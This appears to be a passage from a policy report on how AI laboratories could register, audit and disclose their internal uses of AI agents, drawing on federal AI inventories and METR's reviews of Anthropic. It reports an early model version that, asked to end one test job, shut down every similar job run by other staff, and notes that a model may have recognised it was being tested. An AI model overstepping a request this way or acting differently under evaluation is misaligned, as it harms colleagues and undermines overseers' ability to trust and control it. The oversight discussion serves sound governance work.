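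Listing wider access as a reason in the first question would fix most of this. In addition, the exception for a single new tool should apply only if the tool cannot change important systems.

Another approach is to base the grade directly on permissions. A laboratory would have to assess a system before letting it do any of the following:

- change training code, training data or the tests for other models
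- start a training run
- change its own permissions or the software that monitors it
- do any of these things without a human approval that it previously needed

These powers overlap with Charnock and colleagues' privileged tasks, but permissions are easier to check. Maheshwari and colleagues already ask laboratories to report whether models can modify code or expand their own access, so the test would require little new information. The test could also work in advance, because somebody has to grant the permission. Under the decision tree, by contrast, Version 1 could edit training code for 14 days before an update was due.

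The permissions test also has gaps, as a comparison of four changes shows. In the table, "extensively" refers to how many people use the model.

| Change | "Extensively" | Computing threshold | Decision tree, question 1 | Permissions test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 can edit training code | No review | No new review | Review, unless the laboratory relies on the exception | Review |
| Staff can chat with a new, stronger model | Review if many do | Review if above 10²⁶ | Review | No review |
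| Five testers get a version that never refuses | No review | No new review | Review | No review |
| Version 1 can read one team's calendar | No review | No new review | No review | No review |

Neither the stronger model nor the one that never refuses would need special permissions to help an employee with a weapon. The laboratory should therefore assess a system if either the decision tree or the permissions test flags it. Using both would trigger an assessment for the first three changes but not for the calendar.

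The laboratory would still classify its own uses, and a team in a hurry might decide that its tool did not really "change" training code. An approach like OMB's presumed list would partly fix this. Any system with one of the listed permissions could count as high-risk unless someone outside the team explained in writing why it should not. The laboratory would then tell the regulator how many such explanations it had accepted, just as the federal inventory shows that agencies ruled out 110 uses. If one laboratory had accepted two and another 200, the regulator could question the second one first.

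## Keeping entries up to date

When a laboratory gives an agent a new permission or replaces the model it runs on, the register entry for that agent is wrong until someone updates it. Federal agencies mostly update their lists once a year, so some entries are already out of date when the public first sees them.

After the 43-day government shutdown, OMB delayed its 2025 deadlines for submitting lists by 48 days and for publishing them by 57 days, which moved publication from 2 December to 28 January. Greg Barbaccia said in December that OMB was allowing for the holidays as well as the shutdown. After the original deadline passed, FedScoop found that only a handful of agencies seemed to have posted anything. In its revised instructions, OMB still asked for certain updates "after December 2, 2025", the original publication date.

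The combined list took longer still. In late February, the web page for OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had only a notice that the office was compiling it, and the last update came on 14 April. An entry submitted on the revised deadline of 22 December was 113 days old by then. In that time, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, replaced it with later versions and announced the model publicly.

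### Two growth rates for 2025

Government Executive reported that the number of federal AI uses rose by 105% in 2025, while Brookings put the rise at 69%. Both relied on OMB's figures, but they used different totals for 2024.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline. By 23 January 2025, it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The whole increase came from four agencies that reported late.

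| Late agency | Uses | Flagged as affecting rights or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 240 | 124 |
| Department of Transportation | 66 | 0 |
| Department of Education | 54 | 0 |
| National Credit Union Administration | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 376 | 124 |

The 2025 total of 3,611 is 105% above the first figure and 69% above the second. The 69% rate is better because the 105% rate counts 376 uses from the 2024 reporting year as growth in 2025. Even 69% probably overstates the change. Without NASA, which mostly added research it had not reported before, the rise was about 51%. FedScoop also reported that roughly 9% of the 2025 entries were retired uses.

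The early total was still in use more than a year after OMB replaced it. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* repeated that the number of uses had more than doubled.

The Justice Department's late filing also distorted the share of risky uses, since the department had more than a third of them. *AI in Action* (2024), an official summary of the inventory, put that share at about 13%, but it rose to 16.5% once the department had reported. The 2025 share was 12.3%, which is a clear fall from 16.5% but almost no change from the early figure.

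The same thing could easily happen in a laboratory, where the teams with the most powerful agents may take the longest to describe them. An early total would then make the laboratory look safer than it is. The laboratory should list the teams that have not yet reported beside any total it gives. Each entry should also show the date the use began and the date somebody recorded it. A regulator could then recalculate last quarter's total after the late entries arrived, and would not mistake them for growth in use.

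### Following one entry from year to year

OMB forbids agencies to reuse an old entry's identifier, but it lets them delete the identifier column from their public lists, so outsiders often cannot check whether agencies follow the rule. Brookings found that agencies including the General Services Administration and the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services gave no identifiers in 2025. At the Treasury, the format of identifiers varied from office to office. OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left identifiers out.

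Brookings had to match entries by name, so a renamed use looked like one use ending and another beginning. The FBI's Amazon software disappeared from the Justice Department's list between 2023 and 2024. The FBI may have stopped using it, renamed the entry or withheld it. A permanent number for each entry and an end date would have resolved at least some of this uncertainty.

OMB does not say why it lets agencies drop the numbers. One possible reason is that consecutive numbers can show that entries are missing. If a public list runs from 1 to 100 with seven numbers missing, a reader can guess that the agency withheld seven uses. A laboratory could avoid this by assigning numbers at random. It could then cite these numbers in its summaries to a state without revealing a model's name or how many other entries exist.

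The laboratory would also need a rule for when an entry's number changes. If an entry stands for a task and a set of permissions, a new model version can keep the old number, with the date of the switch recorded. An agent that gains permission to start training runs should get a new number linked to the old one. When one use splits into two, both new entries should link to the original. Otherwise the register would have the same fault as the federal lists, and an investigator could lose track of an agent when it became more dangerous.

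### Uses that start and finish between two lists

OMB counts a use as "retired" only if it was in the previous year's inventory, which leaves another gap. If an agency starts a pilot in February, after publishing its inventory, and ends it in October, the pilot is not "retired" because it was not in that inventory. By the time of the next inventory, it also fits none of the other stages on OMB's form, which are in development, in a pilot and deployed.

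An official could reasonably list the pilot anyway, because OMB wants agencies to include a use when in doubt. A retired use must also stay in the inventory for one more year, but that rule helps only if the pilot counts as retired. An official who wanted to save time could leave the pilot out and cite the definition.

The public lists don't show how often this happens. It could be fairly common, since nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development, and pilots are the most likely to end within a year. The remedy is to list any use that has stopped under a stage called "ended", even if no earlier list included it.

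### Mythos Preview's first 42 days

A gap like this would matter more in a laboratory. Anthropic opened the first early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. A register that recorded only the models in use on 28 January each year, the date of the last federal deadline, would have missed the model's use before the announcement. So would one that recorded the models in use in mid-February and again in mid-May, though a snapshot on 31 March would have included it.

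Staff used several versions during development, so each version may have been in use for much less than 42 days. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and earlier versions caused nearly all of them, including the most severe. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single test job, and it shut down every similar job that other staff were running. A list made on the day of the announcement could have named the final version, which behaved better, and omitted the versions that had caused most of the incidents.

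The chance that a snapshot catches a short use is easy to calculate. If a laboratory takes a snapshot every *T* days and a use lasts *w* days, the chance is

min(1, *w*/*T*).

When snapshots are *T* days apart, a use that lasts *w* days, fewer than *T*, appears only if it starts in the *w* days before a snapshot. Those days make up *w*/*T* of the cycle. A use that lasts at least *T* days always appears. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, a two-week experiment, Mythos Preview's private phase and GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI.

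| Length of use | Yearly snapshot | Quarterly snapshot | Monthly snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 hours | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 14 days | 4% | 15% | 46% |
| 42 days | 12% | 46% | 100% |
| Six months | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that the use runs without a break and is equally likely to start on any day of the cycle. It also assumes that staff list everything active on the day of the snapshot and nothing that has ended. The assumption about the start date is the weakest, because the laboratory chooses that date. A team that wanted to stay off the list could start the day after a snapshot, and the inventory would then miss any use shorter than the gap between snapshots.

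Snapshots also make a laboratory's work look steadier than it is. Suppose a laboratory has 100 uses that run all year and another 100 that last 42 days each, with their start dates spread evenly over the year. A snapshot on an average day would show all the long uses but only about 12 of the short ones.

A cumulative record avoids the problem. The laboratory adds an entry when a use begins, fills in the end date when the use stops, and never deletes the entry. Its quarterly report then covers every use that was active at any time in the quarter, so a 42-day use would appear no matter when it began. The regulator might still hear about it up to three months late. Staff also have to make the entry when the use begins, since they are likely to forget a short experiment by the time the report is due.

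### Reporting by date and reporting by event

Agencies list their AI uses yearly, but they must inform OMB within 30 days when they grant or revoke a waiver for a high-impact use. A laboratory could likewise update its register whenever something important happens.

Developers should update entries on internal use when staff get access to a new model, rather than when customers do. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a new discussion of risk if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last general risk report. The most capable model in the February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much more capable, but the public discussion of its risks came with the announcement in April, after staff had used the model for six weeks.

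| Event | When to update the register | Record that would reveal a missed update |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get a new model or version | Before access opens | Access records |
| An agent gets a new permission | Before the permission takes effect | Permission settings |
| A model or agent misbehaves | The same day, with details to follow | Monitoring alerts |
| A use stops | Within a week | Logs showing no further requests |

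The main weakness of reporting by event is that a regulator cannot easily notice a missing report. If a laboratory fails to report a new permission, the regulator receives nothing, just as it would if nothing had changed. A quarterly report has a due date, so the regulator can tell when one is missing. Such a report, like the one in the decision tree from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, can therefore serve as a backstop. For a register, it could include a signed statement that the laboratory had compared its entries with its logs and found no unreported changes.

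### Registering a model before staff can use it

Anthropic's existing review of a new model before wider internal use is a good time to make the entry. With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of internal agent tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests from staff and monitored what it did. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

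By then, the company had identified a particular version, decided who could use it and considered what it might do. Recording those facts would take minutes. The laboratory could also use the block to keep any version without a register number out of its agent tools. The entry should open when the 24 hours begin, because the testers are already using the model.

An entry written that day would soon have become inaccurate. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work. Anthropic later concluded that it had not tested long-running agent work hard enough, and acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed. The risk grade from the review should therefore be provisional and be reassessed after the first serious incident.

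Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models. But it described the 24-hour hold only for the first usable version of Mythos Preview, and several more versions followed. Each later version would need its own dated line in the register, even if it did not need another full day of tests.

### The cost of updates and the meaning of "material"

If a laboratory has 500 entries, and each changes once a week and takes five minutes to correct, the 26,000 updates a year would take about 2,200 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job. A large laboratory can spare that much staff time. The greater danger is that engineers, interrupted every few days, start clicking through the form without reading it. Software should therefore make most of the updates, as it would for the records of individual runs.

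A regulator could not read 26,000 notices either. Kwon and Casper warn that continuous oversight needs officials or auditors with enough technical knowledge to interpret what they see. The laboratory could record every change and notify the regulator only of material ones, but this again requires deciding which changes are material.

Small changes are the hardest to judge because they can add up. Suppose a laboratory treats a 10% improvement on its coding tests as material, then makes 12 updates that each improve the result by 5%. If it compares each version with the one before, none of the updates is material, although together they improve the result by about 80%. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the second update is material because the combined improvement is just over 10%.

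A rule that entries must be updated when a model gets materially better depends on tests that can still measure improvement. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and staff's impressions. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether the next version was materially better, but they would be much less likely to disagree about whether it could now edit training code. Gaining any permission on a set list should therefore count as a material change, whatever the test results are.

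A large laboratory could put both rules (the comparison with the last assessed version and the list of permissions) in its published framework. California and New York already require the laboratory to explain there how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

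## Who checks the record and who may see it

A laboratory could update its register every day and still leave out an agent or describe one wrongly. So someone other than the team that wrote the entries has to check them, and that person will need to see information the laboratory would rather keep private.

### Checking entries and finding missing ones

An auditor can test whether a register's entries are complete and correct, or search for uses that have no entry. GAO's audit of the 2022 federal inventories mainly tested the entries. GAO judged the data reliable enough to describe what agencies had listed, but its method could not show whether they had listed everything.

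To check a laboratory's register, an auditor would compare its entries with the systems they describe. Suppose the register has 120 entries. The auditor picks 30 at random, looks up each agent's actual permissions and asks the team what the agent does. If ten of the 120 entries were wrong, the sample would miss all ten only about 5% of the time. A sample with no errors would therefore be good evidence that most entries were right, but no evidence about uses outside the register.

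To find uses missing from the register, the auditor needs a source that does not depend on the people who filled it in. For a federal agency, that could be its contracts or published research. A contract would have led an auditor to the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot, for example. The Stanford researchers who searched for inventories in 2022 used an earlier survey of machine learning in government as their independent source. A laboratory's best source is probably its computing records.

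### Estimating how many uses are missing

With a second list, an auditor can also estimate how many uses are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. The formula is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ is the number of uses in the register, *n*₂ is the number the auditor found independently, *m* is the number on both lists and *N* is the estimated total.

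Suppose a laboratory has registered 120 uses. The auditor takes the computing records for a random set of days, traces each job to the team that ran it and finds 80 uses. Of these, 60 are in the register.

| | In the register | Not in the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor found it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Auditor did not find it | 60 | About 20 (estimated) | About 80 |
| Total | 120 | About 40 | About 160 |

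The register contains 60 of the 80 uses the auditor found, or 75%. If it contains the same share of all uses, its 120 entries mean there are about 160 in total. The auditor can name 20 of the roughly 40 missing uses, and the other 20 are an estimate. Allowing for chance alone, a standard calculation gives a range of about 146 to 174 uses, so the register is probably between 69% and 82% complete.

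The estimate depends heavily on matching the lists correctly. If teams had renamed some uses and the auditor recognised only 50 of the 60 matches, the formula would give 192 uses and make the register look 63% complete. Permanent register numbers would prevent most of these errors. But the auditor must not use these numbers to find the uses, because the second list would then contain only registered uses and the register would appear complete.

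The two lists also have to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. An agent that occupies thousands of chips is likely to appear on both, while a short script may appear on neither, which makes the estimate too low. The auditor can reduce this problem by estimating large and small uses separately.

Deliberate concealment causes a worse error. Suppose a team runs another 40 uses and keeps them out of both the register and the ordinary computing records. The true total is now 200 and the register is only 60% complete, but the estimate is still 160 because the three numbers in the formula haven't changed. Searching the same records more carefully would not help. The auditor could instead compare the laboratory's total chip use with the sum of its recorded jobs, since a hidden run still occupies hardware.

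Tips from employees could also reveal hidden uses, but the auditor should keep them off the second list because employees are most likely to report uses that are missing from the register. Adding ten such tips would raise *n*₂ to 90 and leave *m* at 60, which would increase the estimate to 180 regardless of how many uses there really were.

### Who could check a laboratory

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
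|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, including logs | Reports to the board, but works for the company | The board can order staff to cooperate |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the laboratory agrees to share | Separate organisation that needs the laboratory's goodwill | None |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance with the act | Outside the company; depends partly on who chooses and pays | State law requires the audit |
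| Regulator | Summaries, and in the EU further documents on request | Separate from the company | Strong in the EU, weaker in California |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the person's job involves | Own judgement, but may fear losing the job | None |

Internal audit is the obvious place to start because its staff already work within the company's security controls. It is standard in banks and listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe it as independent assurance for the board about how well an organisation manages its risks. They found little evidence that outside assurance of AI laboratories covered company-wide controls rather than particular models.

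Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Checking a register would mostly be a systems audit, which many ordinary IT auditors are suited to do because it concerns logs and access controls. Auditing only the decision-making would be cheaper but could completely miss problems in the systems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

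An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a laboratory has a procedure for registering agents. The auditor needs interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether staff follow it. Gomez and colleagues say that an auditor without this evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gaps affect the conclusions.

The company can hire its own auditors, bring in an outside firm or combine the two. Outsiders may doubt that an in-house team is impartial, particularly if its members helped design the controls they now audit. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must show it more secrets, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can call on outside specialists. For a register, the specialists could choose which days' computing records to sample and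 could check the arithmetic, while in-house staff read any text too sensitive to share.

Yearly audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but they would be too slow for a register that changes every week. Software could compare the register with the logs continuously, and would interrupt engineers less than repeated interviews. Somebody would have to audit the software, since a faulty comparison could leave errors in the register undetected for months.

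Under Illinois's yearly audits, laboratories will no longer be able to decline a review. But the auditor will check compliance with the act, which does not require a register. The auditor could therefore confirm that a laboratory had sent its summaries without counting its agents. A laboratory that promised a register in its published framework would probably give the auditor more to check, because the act penalises laboratories that break their own frameworks. If the laboratory chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditor may also worry about losing next year's contract.

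Regulators can have legal authority and still not know how to use it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Even a short register would help, because officials who can see that an entry exists know what to ask about. California's office would still need the power to demand the evidence, a power the EU's AI Office already has.

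An employee may be the only person who can report a use that a team has hidden from the register and the logs. But most employees see only a small part of the company, and New York's act does not protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowing can supplement the other checks, but nobody can schedule it or treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outside evaluator can learn a lot by agreement with a company, though much still depends on the company. In the first review, from October 2025, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance.

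Anthropic gave METR similar access to review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or cause other serious harm. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages that it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR considered the scope of each cut, the stated reason, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the cut affected any of METR's disagreements. It accepted all five cuts, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

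METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found parts of the argument weak. The model might have realised that Anthropic was testing it, and the main evidence on the limits of its abilities came from a small staff survey. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of an unreleased model would not have that evidence.

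The private answers both reassured METR and raised new doubts. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had problems with its method and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less concerned about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report. Readers cannot tell that information is missing if a company left it out instead of redacting it.

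Outside reviewers can also catch simple mistakes. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

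METR had more editorial freedom when it examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies gave METR access to the models' raw reasoning and had no right to approve the published findings. But each company could redact its own non-public information, and until it approved any of that information for release, it could withdraw without an announcement. Readers might therefore never know if a fifth company had joined and dropped out. METR also says that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement, and that it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central.

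Later reviews did not steadily become more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) drew only on Anthropic's August report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced broader access for evaluators.

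METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed went much deeper. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it wanted to hold back confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

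METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close to two that estimate was. An outsider who sees both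 versions can point out such differences.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not, and urged it to do so next time. Such a review would depend less on management's goodwill than one that management arranged.

### What federal agencies may withhold

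The federal inventory rules require agencies to publish inventory information unless they can identify a reason for an exception. The exceptions OMB recognises include those in the Freedom of Information Act, one of which protects trade secrets that companies have given the government.

Agencies may not withhold a use from the public to avoid embarrassment or to conceal an administrative error or a violation of the law. These rules came after fiscal year 2022, when 353 of the 1,241 uses (28%) were not public because agencies withheld them or left the question blank.

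Agencies must publish some figures even about AI uses that stay secret, such as how many high-impact AI safeguards they have waived for each use. A laboratory could likewise publish the number of entries it withheld, with separate totals for entries covering agents that can change training code or start training runs.

A ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment is hard to enforce at an AI lab, because the same information may also be commercially valuable. For example, a report that an agent ruined a week of experiments might reveal which experiments the lab was running. The lab should have to keep the incident in the published entry and remove only the details of the experiments. An outside reader with the full version could judge each redaction by criteria like METR's.

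### What laboratories could disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that laboratories might disclose about internal models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each, they give the benefit of disclosure, the risk to the company and a way to reduce that risk.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
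| Capabilities | Relation to public models, test scores, share of computing | Shows how dangerous a model may be and how fast research is moving | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish after a delay or in rounded form; give details privately |
| Usage | Tasks, time without human steering, share of training changes that experts review | Shows what could go wrong and how far it might spread | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish broad summaries; give details to trusted outsiders |
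| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, tests of safeguards, results of misalignment tests | Gives evidence that safeguards work and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers or makes the company look careless | Publish general accounts; send sensitive documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, responses to bad behaviour, policy reviews | Shows who is accountable and whether staff can raise concerns | Exposes weak procedures and may discourage self-criticism | Publish summaries; keep detailed reviews confidential |

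For capabilities, Charnock and colleagues want to know how an internal model relates to the ones on sale. If it is a variant of a public model, outsiders can infer something about its safety training. If a model influenced the development of its successors, investigators could trace a fault in a later model back through earlier ones. But announcing a new model family can alert rivals to a training run long before release. The paper therefore proposes telling auditors and regulators first and the public later.

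Usage is the category closest to a register. Charnock and colleagues point out that some companies already publish general statements about it, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of later versions. A broad summary would add little risk beyond these statements, but it would also add little information unless it stated how much freedom the agents had. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, though discouraging dangerous uses is part of a regulator's job.

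The paper distinguishes safety training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually describe the training without showing anyone how to defeat it. A precise description of a monitoring system is more dangerous, so the company would share it only with trusted outsiders.

Governance disclosures could backfire in two ways. A company that must publish its findings may avoid investigating its own procedures too closely. It might also defend weak rules by pointing to a rival whose published rules are weaker. Confidential reviews would help with the first problem but might help less with the second, since companies could still compare public summaries.

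If a laboratory cannot disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four items:

- the bad behaviour it monitors for and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- the safety mitigations in place
- the share of changes to its training process that human experts review, and how they review them

The last item is the most useful for checking a register because an auditor can compare the percentage with the company's code history. The other three are mostly descriptions. None of the four requires a list of uses, so a company could provide them all without revealing that it had forgotten to register an agent.

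Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the document that accompanies each new model. Such a section would cover the agents that helped build that model but could leave out continuing research and testing. They also want new uses on privileged tasks reported even if an earlier safety case covered the risk, so that significant uses are recorded.

The paper acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify what companies state, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because others can later use their written statements against them. That is too optimistic for internal uses. A written record deters false statements only if somebody may eventually learn the truth, and outsiders would not normally learn what an unlisted agent had done.

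### A confidential annex on insiders

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a template for risk reports that separates information about insider threats from information about misbehaving models. A report on insiders would cover how many people can access a model's weights, how the company vets them and how it watches for suspicious activity. Publishing it in full would show a malicious employee where to look for weaknesses, so they would send it to the regulator as a confidential annex. They compare it to the results of security tests, which, for the same reason, companies rarely publish.

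They consider information about misbehaving models more suitable for a public summary, but warn that a future model could encounter the summary in its training data or while searching the internet, and learn how the company monitors its agents. Companies should consider this when deciding what to redact. They should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it solely because the information is confidential.

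A register could follow the same division. The training team's coding agent in the earlier example uses an unreleased model, changes code without approval and can start training runs. Different readers could see different parts of its entry.

| Reader | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Agents change training software, some without approval; the share of changes that people review |
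| The regulator | The agent's exact permissions, its register number, its incidents and the number of entries withheld from the public |
| An auditor at the laboratory | The logs, the records of individual runs and samples of the code |
| The few officials who may read the annex | How many employees can use the unreleased model and how the company vets and monitors them |

### Trade secrets, security and competition

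The most serious objection to wider disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Suppose an entry showed that a laboratory's agents write and grade problems for training the next model. A rival would learn that the method worked well enough to use, which might save it months of failed experiments. The laboratory could not take the information back, and fines or apologies would not restore its lead. Even total computing use can reveal secrets, since a sudden rise in computing for internal work may mean that the laboratory has a new model.

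Delays and broad summaries protect companies from much of this, but they also make the information much less useful. In METR's study of Anthropic, the evidence that best supported the conclusions was also what the company most wanted to keep from competitors. On such points, the public may have to rely on a reviewer's conclusion. The reviewer should then disclose who paid for the work, what the company was allowed to remove and whether the missing evidence mattered. Companies have a much weaker case for keeping secret whether an agent may act without approval, because a rival would learn little from it.

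Security is a strong objection to copying sensitive files to many places. A state office that held detailed accounts of every leading laboratory's monitoring would attract attackers, who already target evaluators. A security update from METR (2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they got no sensitive information in either case, but considered both near misses.

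Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading the material on the laboratory's premises. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models and capped how much Apollo could request. An auditor could inspect logs in the same way and take away only counts and conclusions. The laboratory would then control the room and the computers, so the auditor would need the right to choose the sample and to report any refusal.

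Competition creates problems even if nothing leaks. If one laboratory discloses moving much of its computing power to automated research, others may feel they have to follow. A laboratory that reports 30 incidents may also look worse than one that never checked for any. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded figures and reporting privately to regulators. A rule covering every large laboratory would also help, because no company would have to disclose first, though the rule might not apply to competitors abroad.

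The worry that disclosure discourages self-criticism is strongest for investigations that a company can choose not to start. It is weaker for permissions, running times and computing use, which the company's software can record without anyone deciding to investigate. Regulators should ask for those facts first, and give companies some protection when they report problems they found themselves.
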